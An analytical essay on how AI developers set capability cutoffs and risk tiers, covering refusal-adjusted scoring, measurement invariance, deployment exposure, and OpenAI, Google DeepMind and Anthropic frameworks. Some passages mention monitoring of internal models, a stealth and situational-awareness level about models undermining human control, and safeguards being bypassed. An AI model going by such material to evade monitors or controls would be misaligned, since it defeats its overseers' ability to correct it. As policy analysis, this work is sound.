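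A better reason for different cutoffs is that two models with the same score may differ in what they can do. Psychologists study this under the name of measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition, which William Meredith published in 1993. Let X be the score, ξ the ability it is supposed to measure, F the probability distribution of scores, and g a group. The test is invariant for that group if

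F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level of ability y. In other words, once we know a test-taker's ability, knowing the group tells us nothing more about the likely score.

A simple model shows how invariance can fail. Write the score as

X = α + λξ + ε,

where α is a starting level, λ is the number of points gained per unit of ability, and ε is random error. If two groups have different values of α or λ, equal abilities give different average scores. Suppose α is 0 and λ is 1 for family A, while α is 5 and λ is 0.8 for family B. If danger begins at an ability of 45, the matching scores are 45 for family A and 41 for family B. If it begins at 70, they are 70 and 61, and at 25 the two families have the same score. Subtracting a fixed number of points from one family's cutoff would therefore be right at only one level of ability.

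Invariance can also fail between models and people. Sühr and colleagues object to treating an AI system's results on human tests as evidence of human traits such as intelligence or personality. They compare this to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may give a reading even though the robot has no pulse. The objection is weaker for laboratory troubleshooting because that skill is much narrower than intelligence, but it still applies to cutoffs taken from experts' scores. A virologist who scores 31% on a written test has usually also learned to handle samples and notice when a culture looks wrong, but the same score from a model is not evidence of those skills.

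#### Checking individual questions

Evaluators can check each question for differences between model families. A question shows differential item functioning if models from two families have different chances of answering it correctly despite having the same ability. An evaluator sorts the models into bands of similar ability and compares the families within each band. If 60% of one family and 40% of the other answer correctly in one band, their odds are 1.5 and 0.67, a ratio of 2.25. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines these ratios across the bands. Educational testers then rate the difference A, B or C, for negligible, moderate or large.

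In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) ran this check on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. They compared several families of open models with 319 models from the Llama family. The share of questions rated B or C was 30.2% for the Yi family, 42.9% for Mixtral and 44.9% for Solar. In all three families, the share was more than seven percentage points higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects.

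These are large shares, but they don't show that any family's total score is too high or too low. The ability bands came from performance on the same test, so a family that does unexpectedly badly on some questions must do unexpectedly well on others to end up in the same band. If a family's training lowered its results equally on every question, the method would not detect it. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a related problem with translated tests. The usual check requires groups matched on ability, but an evaluator would match them on overall performance, which the test's language also affects.

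The check therefore needs an outside measure of ability, which is hard to find. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently, and some benchmarks agreed more closely with others in the same format than with others on the same subject. An evaluator who suspects that a virology score understates one family's ability can't settle the question just by running another test labeled "virology". Laboratory trials would be better evidence, though they are expensive.

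### How to treat refusals

Refusals are the clearest case of models with equal knowledge getting different scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that refusal strictness was a separate trait in the safety tests they analysed, with a correlation of only 0.01 with truthfulness. They did not test hazardous knowledge, but developers can change how often a model refuses without changing what it knows. A raw score on a biology test therefore depends on both the model's knowledge and its tendency to refuse.

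Let q be the share of questions a model refuses and k the share it gets right among those it answers. There are three obvious ways to score the test:

- Counting refusals as wrong gives (1 − q)k, the raw score.
- Leaving refusals out gives k.
- Counting refusals as correct gives (1 − q)k + q.

OpenAI's refusal-adjusted scores count refusals as correct, while SecureBio excludes them from the scores on its own tests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the High-level tests, so the treatment of refusals matters more for Astra.

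On the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, Astra answered 38 questions correctly and 6 incorrectly, and it refused or did not fully answer the other 16. Its raw score of 63.3% is below the 80% cutoff. Leaving out the 16 questions gives 86.4%, and the refusal-adjusted score is 90%, so either correction puts Astra above the cutoff. Astra would have needed to answer 10 of the 16 correctly to reach 80%. It would have got about four right by guessing, or about fourteen at its success rate on the other questions. On the other three High-level tests, all three scoring methods put Astra on the same side of the cutoff.

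The choice of correction matters more for a weaker model that refuses often. Suppose a model would get 30% of the questions on TroubleshootingBench right but refuses a fifth of them at random. Its score is 24%, 30% or 44%, depending on how refusals are counted. Only the upper estimate, which counts them as correct, is above the cutoff of 36.4%. If the developer trains the model to refuse half the questions, that estimate rises to 65%, although the model has learned no biology. If the model refused every question, the estimate would be 100%. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores to safety training, not to greater capability. An upper estimate is useful for ruling a capability out, but it can be misleading as a measure of progress.

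Leaving refusals out of the score avoids this inflation only if the refused questions are about as easy for the model as the others. This method is most likely to remove hazardous questions, which matter most for the label. Suppose half the questions are ordinary and the model can answer 90% of them correctly, while the other half are hazardous and it can answer 50%. If it refuses all the hazardous ones, its score is 90%, but the true figure is 70%. If it could instead answer more of the hazardous questions than the ordinary ones, the score would be too low.

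### Correcting the score or moving the cutoff

Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse avoids having to guess what refusals hide. That version is also closer to what an attacker would have after getting around the safeguards, or after stealing the model and retraining it. OpenAI used these "helpful-only" versions for three of its newer Critical-level biology tests. The helpful-only version did better than the ordinary one at predicting which coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 against 0.42) and at predicting mutations (a loss of 12.58 against 13.13, where lower is better), but worse on the protein SHP2 (0.35 against 0.40).

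Refusing less should not reduce a model's knowledge of SHP2, so this difference probably comes from chance or from side effects of the extra training. OpenAI used the better result from each pair, which is cautious but biases the score slightly upward. If two versions are equally able and their errors are independent, normally distributed and equal in size, the better score will be too high by 0.56 standard errors on average.

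Moving the cutoff can produce the same label as correcting the score. The corrected score k is above a cutoff c exactly when the raw score is above c(1 − q). For Astra's tacit-knowledge test, the 80% cutoff would become 58.7%, and Astra's raw score of 63.3% exceeds that. However, the developer would need a new cutoff for every model and every change in refusal training. Correcting the score lets the developer use one cutoff for all of them and keeps the adjustment visible beside the result. It is usually best to test a version that doesn't refuse, use the upper estimate as a check, and keep the cutoff fixed.

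Some differences are harder to correct in this way. An evaluator may have software designed for one family and little experience with another, so the second family's scores fall further short of its real ability. If the likely shortfall is 8 points instead of 3, the buffer from the earlier formula has to increase by 5 points and the cutoff has to drop by 5.

The evaluator also has to decide how far to trust an estimated difference. Suppose families typically differ by about 5 points in how much the test understates their capability, and the estimate for a new family has a standard error of 5 points. The best adjustment is the estimated difference multiplied by 5²/(5² + 5²), or one half, so an estimated difference of 10 points justifies moving the cutoff by only 5. If the standard error were 15 points, the adjustment would be 1 point, which would hardly justify separate cutoffs.

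### One level of risk for every group

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have argued over a similar question about people. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) use diabetes screening as their example. Earlier research suggests that patients typically benefit from screening if their diabetes risk is above 1.5%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues fitted models to survey data on 18,000 American adults and found that estimates based only on age and body mass index were systematically wrong for different ethnic groups.

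For instance, a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 had an estimated risk of about 1.15%, but the actual rate among Asian patients with that estimate was close to 2%. A 40-year-old White patient with an index of 20.5 had an estimated risk of 1.9% and an actual risk of 1.3%. Applying the 1.5% cutoff to these estimates leaves the first patient unscreened and screens the second unnecessarily. Across the whole sample, it would miss nearly 14% of Asian patients, all of whom could expect to benefit from screening, and would screen about 9% of White patients who could expect to be worse off for it.

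Chohlas-Wood and colleagues recommend including ethnicity in the estimate and keeping the same 1.5% threshold for everyone. The risk threshold is then the same for every group, but the matching cutoff on the original score differs. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make the general argument for applying one threshold to accurate risk estimates in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. For AI models, the equivalent is to set each family's cutoff at the score where its chance of danger reaches the same level, such as the 20% in the earlier example. If that chance corresponds to a score of 45 in one family and 35 in another, those are the right cutoffs.

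This is very different from giving the upper label to the same share of each family. With the 1.5% threshold, 76% of White patients and 93% of Asian patients qualify for screening. Equalizing the shares at 85% would require thresholds of about 1% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Some White patients would then have a test they don't need, and some Asian patients would miss one that would help them. Fitting boundaries separately to families A and B is a similar mistake, because it compares each model only with others in its family.

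#### Unequal error rates

The main objection to a single risk threshold is that it can distribute mistakes very unevenly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that three reasonable conditions usually conflict: a score means the same risk in each group, people who are positive cases have the same average score in each group, and people who are negative cases do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same overall rate of positive cases.

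The same conflict arises with error rates. Suppose a perfectly calibrated test sorts models into two groups, one in which each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and one in which each has a 40% chance. Safeguards are worthwhile when the chance is above 20%, so only the second group gets them. Families C and D have 100 models each.

| | Family C | Family D |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a 40% chance of danger | 80 | 20 |
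| Models with a 10% chance of danger | 20 | 80 |
| Dangerous models left without safeguards | 2 of 34 | 8 of 16 |
| Harmless models given safeguards | 48 of 66 | 12 of 84 |

Harmless models are five times as likely to get unnecessary safeguards in family C as in family D, while dangerous models are far more likely to go without safeguards in family D. But changing either family's rule would raise the expected loss, because the 20% cutoff already gives the choice with the lower expected loss for every model.

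People who want equal error rates reply that average loss isn't all that matters. A harmless person in a high-rate group is burdened because of what other members do. An AI model has no comparable claim to fair treatment, but its developer might. A small company with a harmless model could reasonably object if a regulator restricted that model because similar ones from other companies were dangerous.

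A more even distribution can also reduce the total benefit only slightly. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a programme with a fixed budget for rides to court, in which Black residents lived farther away on average and so cost more to transport. The plan that maximized extra court appearances produced 730 and gave Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides reduced the total to 710. A regulator with few expert testers might likewise accept slightly worse targeting to examine every developer.

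For AI, the lack of data is a bigger problem than unfairness. The diabetes researchers could compare their estimates with the health of thousands of patients in each group. Nobody has a comparable record of which AI models proved dangerous, so an evaluator can't check whether a score of 35 in one model family implies the same risk as 45 in another. The argument for one level of risk is sound, but until trials provide evidence, the score cutoffs derived from it depend heavily on expert judgement.

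### How the number of users affects the cutoff

The same model can also need different safeguards in different deployments. Let h(s) be the expected yearly harm per user from a model with score s and no safeguards, and let N be the number of users. If safeguards cost C a year and prevent all the harm, they are worthwhile when N × h(s) exceeds C.

Suppose harm per user rises tenfold for every 10 points on the test, so that

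h(s) = h₀ × 10^((s − s₀)/10),

where h₀ is the harm at a reference score s₀. Setting the total harm equal to the cost gives

cutoff = s₀ + 10 × log₁₀( C / (N × h₀) ).

If C is a fixed sum, each tenfold increase in users lowers the cutoff by 10 points. If C grows in proportion to the number of users, C/N stays the same and the cutoff doesn't move. The shift is larger when harm rises more slowly with the score. If it took 20 points for harm to rise tenfold, each tenfold increase in users would lower the cutoff by 20 points.

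Real safeguards have both fixed costs and costs that grow with use. Finding and fixing weaknesses before release costs about the same however many people use the model, while a monitor that checks conversations costs more as use grows. In the table, the expected harm at a score of 30 is one cent per user per year.

| Users | Cutoff if safeguards cost $1 million | Cutoff if they cost 10 cents per user | Cutoff with both costs |
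|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70 | 40 | 70.0 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 40 | 60.0 |
| 1 million | 50 | 40 | 50.4 |
| 10 million | 40 | 40 | 43.0 |
| 100 million | 30 | 40 | 40.4 |

With both costs, the cutoff falls by almost 20 points between 10,000 users and a million, but by only 10 between a million and 100 million. For a very large service, the number of users hardly affects the cutoff. The assumption that safeguards prevent all the harm has a smaller effect. If they prevented only half, every cutoff in the table would be three points higher.

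#### Who the users are

The mix of users can affect the cutoff even when the number of users doesn't. If one user in 10,000 is malicious and vetting reduces this to one in a million, the harm per user falls by a factor of 100 and the cutoff rises by 20 points, provided the cost stays the same. Vetting alone can't achieve this if attackers can take over vetted accounts. If they hijack one account in 100,000, most of the malicious users in the vetted group are hijackers, and the cutoff should rise by less than 10 points.

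Total users may be a poor measure of the number of attackers. A determined attacker will seek out a capable model whether it has one million users or 100 million. If the same fifty attackers would sign up in both cases, growth adds no harm. The cutoff should then go up instead of down if costs rise in proportion to users. But if most misuse comes from people who happen to have the model and act on impulse, harm grows with the number of users.

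When the worry is that the model itself will take harmful actions, exposure depends on how many tasks it does, how long it works without supervision and which systems it can reach, rather than on how many people use it. A few hundred employees who give a model access to their company's code and training systems may create more exposure of this kind than millions of people who ask it for recipes.

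### What the developers vary

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic vary safeguards and access by deployment, usually without changing the capability threshold. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the most detailed example. When it announced Astra's Critical label in September, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified defenders. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, but it has the same Critical label for all these users.

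Astra's completion rates depend heavily on the user's level of access. OpenAI tested it on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On tasks that imitate an attack to test a network's defences, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, so some restrictions remain. Individual members must turn on extra account security to use the programme, which helps protect against hijacked accounts. OpenAI also has a programme that gives vetted life-science organizations access to some potentially dual-use biological outputs.

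Google considers the number and type of users when it judges the risk that remains after safeguards. According to its framework, small private deployments may pose much less risk than large public ones. The company may skip the critical capability assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. It can do so even when the model has reached a Critical Capability Level. This exemption is consistent with the exposure formula, but the framework sets no maximum number of testers.

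Anthropic's published plan for the most basic chemical and biological threshold includes exemptions for trusted users from its classifier guards, the automated filters on conversations. Another Anthropic threshold makes deployment part of the definition. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. The same model might meet this description inside an AI company but not in a small shop, so a test score alone can't determine whether the threshold applies.

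#### Use inside the company

For misuse, Google requires deployment safeguards only for external releases, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for insiders. For risks from automated research and from models acting against their developers' wishes, it also requires them for high-risk internal use. The distinction makes sense if employees are few and well vetted but the models they use have unusual access.

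OpenAI's monitoring of Astra likewise covers internal work, and it can alert staff to stop a task. Although internal models have no customers, Anthropic includes one in its regular Risk Reports if it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this covers any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

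#### When similar models are already available

A developer may also argue that its model adds little marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what would happen anyway, because attackers can already use another model. Google counts this in favour of a release if the other model is public, has reached the same capability level and has less effective safeguards.

Under the exposure formula, if attackers already have an unprotected model with score a, a new model adds only h(s) − h(a) per user. If the cutoff would otherwise be 50, an unprotected public model that scores 40 raises it by less than half a point, because that model is only a tenth as harmful as one that scores 50. A public model that scores 50 raises the cutoff to 53, and one that scores 60 raises it to 60.4. A strong enough unprotected public model therefore nearly removes the case for safeguards on weaker models.

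This reasoning can fail when several developers use it at once. If two companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its model adds no risk beyond the other's. But attackers can use either one, so the harm would disappear only if both companies added safeguards.

Anthropic permits marginal-risk arguments with conditions. If one plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need to approve it. When industry-wide risk is high and the argument is part of the justification, Anthropic must also use the report to compare competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain what it did to encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even if its own contribution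 is small. These conditions make the argument harder to use casually, but they don't limit how much risk Anthropic can justify with it.

#### Releasing the weights

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets anyone run it and remove its safeguards. Vetting users and monitoring for misuse then no longer work, so the relevant harm is what would result if anyone could use the model without restrictions. Google's framework notes that releasing weights can give attackers critical capabilities, but it allows weaker security if the company judges that the benefits of release outweigh the risks.

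The developer also can't recall an open model's weights if it later finds a problem. It can add safeguards to a model on its own servers when the next test reveals one. If better prompts and tools raise a model's effective score by half a point a month, a hosted model tested every six months needs an allowance of 3 points, while an open model that people will use for three years needs 18. The cutoff for an open release should therefore be 15 points lower, before accounting for its wider range of users.

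### The case for keeping cutoffs the same

Using different cutoffs makes labels harder to compare, as does refitting boundaries over time. If the label changed with the deployment, the same model could be "High" for the public and unlabelled for researchers. Developers avoid this by keeping one capability label and stating separately who gets access and with which safeguards. Correcting scores for refusals before applying a common cutoff also keeps labels comparable.

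Exceptions also give developers room to bargain. The model with scores of 24%, 30% and 44% is below the 36.4% cutoff under two of the three treatments of refusals, so a developer who could choose the treatment after seeing the results could almost always avoid the label. The developer should fix the method beforehand, as with the cutoff itself. Requiring the same evidence for raising a cutoff as for lowering one would also help, since developers have little reason to ask for a stricter rule.

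Separate cutoffs also call for caution because attackers can pick the model with the weakest protection. Suppose five families have separate cutoffs, each with an independent, normally distributed error of 4 points. The highest of the five will be about 4.7 points too high on average, and a well-informed attacker will look for a model just below it. A common cutoff has one error, which is equally likely to make it too high or too low. But if families differ by more than 4 points in what their scores mean, a common cutoff underprotects the family whose scores most understate its ability. Separate cutoffs are worthwhile only when evaluators can measure the differences more precisely than that.

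Exceptions for small deployments can also outlast the conditions that justified them. If the safeguard cost is fixed and harm rises tenfold every 10 points, a cutoff that is right for 10,000 testers is 30 points too high for 10 million users. A service can grow that much without anyone making a new decision about risk. If the exception included a maximum number of users, the developer would have to reconsider it before the service grew past that limit.

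## How many tiers to have, and who may move them

Three AI companies have changed their own rules on risk levels. OpenAI's safety framework began in 2023 with four levels and has had two since April 2025. In 2026, Google DeepMind added a new kind of level, and Anthropic stopped listing in advance the safeguards that future levels would need.

### When an extra tier is worth having

Using a tier label instead of the score doesn't make a decision worse if each tier has one action that is best for every score in it, so splitting a tier helps only if the two parts need different actions. Suppose a developer can release a model as it is, add light safeguards, or add full safeguards. Light safeguards add a fixed loss of 1 and prevent 80% of the expected harm, while full safeguards add a fixed loss of 4 and prevent 98%. If H is the expected harm without safeguards, in the same units, the expected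 losses for the three options are H, 1 + 0.2H and 4 + 0.02H.

| Expected harm without safeguards | Release as it is | Light safeguards | Full safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.60 | 4.06 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 3.00 | 4.20 |
| 50 | 50.00 | 11.00 | 5.00 |

Light safeguards are the best choice when H is between 1.25 and about 16.7, so the developer needs three tiers with boundaries at those values. With only two tiers, one for release and one for full safeguards, the best boundary is about 4.1. The developer then loses an extra 1.40 on a model with an expected harm of 3 and an extra 1.20 on one with an expected harm of 10.

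If light safeguards prevented only 20% of the harm, they would never be the best choice, and a middle tier that triggered them would add nothing. They would be better than plain release only when H was above 5, but full safeguards would already be better than light ones when H was above about 3.8.

Each option's loss is a straight line in H, so each option is best over at most one unbroken range of H. A developer with three options therefore needs at most three tiers. An option could be a safeguard, another round of testing, or a report to a regulator.

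Measurement error is a fairly weak argument for having fewer tiers. The actions on either side of a well-placed boundary are equally good at that boundary, so misclassifying a model close to it adds little loss. For example, if a model with an expected harm of 1.5 wrongly gets no safeguards, the expected loss is 1.50 instead of 1.30. A better argument is that every tier needs a definition that people can apply and a response that is ready before a model reaches it.

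### OpenAI removes Low and Medium

The 2023 version of the *Preparedness Framework* used the labels Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was Medium or below after mitigations, and could develop it further only if that risk was High or below. The boundary between Low and Medium affected neither decision.

OpenAI removed the two lower labels, Low and Medium, in April 2025 because, according to the framework's change log, they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the change, describes the two remaining thresholds as mapping to specific operational commitments. This criterion is almost exactly the test of whether a tier triggers a different action, which the boundary between Low and Medium failed.

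*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends the old labels. It acknowledges that every new model would be at least Low and every decent one at least Medium, but argues that the four labels helped readers think about how models differed by giving them a scale from 0 for no danger to 4 for Critical. Such a scale is useful, but test scores show differences better, because the two labels below High can show only one change, from Low to Medium.

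The same revision changed what "High" meant. In 2023, the label that controlled release described the risk left after mitigations, so a High rating was a reason to withhold a model. From 2025, it described the model's capability, and OpenAI judged the safeguards separately, so a High rating became a reason to protect the model. Even under the old rule, OpenAI could release a model that was High before mitigations if the mitigations brought it down to Medium. The change was therefore smaller than it sounds in Fortune (2025), which reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate precautions, after previously ruling out anything above "medium".

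The Critical tier called for a different action, but OpenAI had not worked that action out in advance. Under the 2025 framework, the company had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that tier, but it had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra.

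OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes what the company did instead. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some Astra training continued under stricter controls. The pauses were also a response to a separate security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The possible Critical rating had substantial consequences, but OpenAI designed many of them while the model was already in training.

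### Google DeepMind adds a lower level

Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post the company updated for the change, these levels help it spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. A model at a tracked level may already be able to contribute to significant harm, even if it never becomes capable enough for severe harm. Alert thresholds, by contrast, warn that a model is approaching a Critical Capability Level.

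*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, explains that reaching a tracked level triggers an assessment and mitigations proportionate to the lower level of harm. Previously, the framework's mitigation requirements applied mainly at the critical levels. The tracked levels therefore trigger a different action, like the light safeguards in the example.

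It is hard to tell when a model has reached a tracked level. There are two such levels, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness, which covers a model's ability to understand its circumstances and act without detection. The tracked and critical levels for weapons are defined almost identically, but one refers to "significant" harm and the other to "severe" harm. According to the GovAI analysis, the framework doesn't explain how these differ in practice. The stealth definition is also vague, according to the analysis, because it depends on whether Google can rule out that the model significantly undermines human control but doesn't specify which evaluations would settle this.

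Suppose two evaluators agree that a model could help a small group carry out an attack that kills 200 people. If one calls this significant and the other severe, they will choose different mitigations. OpenAI's framework avoids some of this ambiguity by defining severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A similar figure for significant harm would make Google's lower tier much easier to apply.

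### Anthropic gives up the single ladder

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, used AI Safety Levels, a numbered series that applied to both models and safeguards. The company has since split this series into separate parts, largely because models' abilities did not all improve at the same rate.

In October 2024, Anthropic redefined the levels as groups of safeguards only. It also kept its threshold for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help, but made the required response less demanding. Reaching the threshold had automatically called for stronger safeguards. Anthropic decided that the ability didn't justify them at the level it had first considered, so it made the threshold a checkpoint that triggers more testing and faster preparation instead.

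In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the evaluations for the next level by the time it had models at the current one, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might help a novice make a known weapon while being far from automating research. A single set of levels would either delay the biological safeguards until the model could also automate research, or require safeguards for research that the model couldn't yet do. Separate thresholds let each ability trigger its own response. Anthropic promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

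The February 2026 rewrite went further by recommending that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low, because Anthropic had found that listing specific controls for future capabilities was "overly rigid". Anthropic still uses the numbered levels for safeguards already in place. An argument can cover new attacks and defences, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. An outsider could at least check whether a control on a preset list was present.

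The rewrite also removed a tier that did trigger an action. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy had a threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it committed Anthropic to writing an affirmative case, an explanation of how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The rewrite kept only the higher threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In its July 2026 text, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding mitigations, which would bring back something like the tier it removed.

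### What experts say about the number

In the Oxford memo *Risk Tiers*, Caputo and colleagues give an example with four tiers, "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", but don't recommend a number. They write that the number and the cutoffs should depend on society's tolerance for risk and on the sources of the risk. They say a regulator could either require particular mitigations for each tier or set an acceptable level of risk and let the developer choose the cheapest way to reach it.

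The number of useful tiers depends on what the regulator sets. If it requires particular mitigations, it needs a tier for each package of them. If it only sets an acceptable level of risk, a single boundary can be enough for most purposes, because the developer must bring every model below it. Finer tiers above that boundary might still help to decide how much evidence the developer has to provide.

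In the separate survey of 166 experts in September and October 2024, participants mostly rejected a single threshold but did not agree on an alternative. Agreement is again measured on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| There should be one risk threshold, for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| There should be two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.02 |
| There should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.50 |
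| There should be several tiers of capability thresholds | 0.90 |
| Different capabilities should have different thresholds | 1.06 |

A quarter of the participants neither agreed nor disagreed that there should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds, and Schuett and colleagues report that several thought the best number depended on the context. The survey asked about tiers in general, without specifying what each would trigger, so it's not surprising that the experts didn't agree on a number. The strongest result in the table supports Anthropic's decision to separate capabilities.

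They agreed much more about who should set thresholds. Leaving the decision to AI companies alone scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements, and leaving it to governments alone scored −0.42. Panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people scored 1.08. Caputo and colleagues likewise argue that the public and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, though the companies have most of the technical knowledge.

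### A cutoff at twice the usual rate of progress

Anthropic has had trouble applying its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, even though the threshold contains an exact number. In the February 2026 policy, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic revised the wording in April to reflect its intent better, and again in July. In the July change log, it describes the threshold as an attempt to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

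Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as in two ordinary years. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows 9-fold in an ordinary year and would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate. Making researchers twice as productive doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

The July revision settled a case the earlier wording had left open. Suppose progress on some index of capabilities would have slowed from 14 points a year to 7 without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to 14. AI has doubled the rate from what it would have been, but the overall rate hasn't changed. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because progress might continue at the same pace. Under the July text, the threshold is crossed only if the company observes or expects progress at double both the rate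 it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is responsible for much of the increase and that further acceleration will follow.

Even with this definition, the result depends on how one measures the rate. One method chooses a date, called the breakpoint, fits one line to the scores of models before it and another to the scores of models after it, then divides the second slope by the first. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, this ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 depending on the breakpoint, so the choice of breakpoint can determine whether the ratio exceeds the cutoff of 2.

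An invented example shows why the breakpoint matters so much. Six models, released at equal intervals, score 100, 107, 114, 121, 131 and 155. Each slope comes from the first and last scores in its period.

| Breakpoint | Points per release before | Points per release after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third model | 7.0 | 13.7 | 1.95 |
| Fourth model | 7.0 | 17.0 | 2.43 |
| Fifth model | 7.75 | 24.0 | 3.10 |

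With the latest breakpoint, the second slope depends on only two models. If the later model had scored 147 instead of 155, the ratio would be 2.06 instead of 3.10. An early breakpoint uses more data but mixes fast progress with the slower progress before it. A developer who wants a cutoff of 2 to be binding therefore has to fix the index, the breakpoint and the line-fitting method before seeing the scores.

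On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. That is almost exactly at the cutoff, but Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities in general and uses a different baseline. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

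The decision therefore depended on the words "or expect". They are useful because waiting to see several generations of fast progress could leave too little time to prepare. But outsiders can check expectations much less easily than past scores, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic used its discretion to declare the threshold reached earlier, but it could have used the same wording to wait, by forecasting slower progress.

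The declaration has consequences under the July policy. If a Risk Report covers a model past this threshold and has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must see a fuller version and publish comments on it. Anthropic also plans to do more ambitious security research at this point and to keep complete logs of all critical AI development work. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

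### Fixed cutoffs and revised ones

Fixing a cutoff in advance makes it harder for a developer to change it to suit a valuable new model. If the cutoff on a test is 36% and the new model scores 38%, a developer that can still change the cutoff can find a technical reason to prefer 40%. Outsiders can also check whether the developer followed a fixed rule without knowing what the developer was thinking.

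Williams and Freund make a similar point about Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The commitment meant that going ahead without them would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and a pause would have been a credible signal of serious risk. They worry that other companies may use Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment as an excuse to weaken their own. But they are less troubled than some critics, because a footnote had always let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones, and they doubt that Anthropic would have paused.

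OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's, so it can't simply match the weakest competitor. However, OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

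Developers also have good reasons to revise cutoffs, because models saturate tests and researchers learn more about how an attack might happen. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 to follow the threat more closely. The threshold now depends on whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. In 2024, Anthropic also argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. A developer that could not correct a mistaken cutoff would keep applying safeguards in the wrong places.

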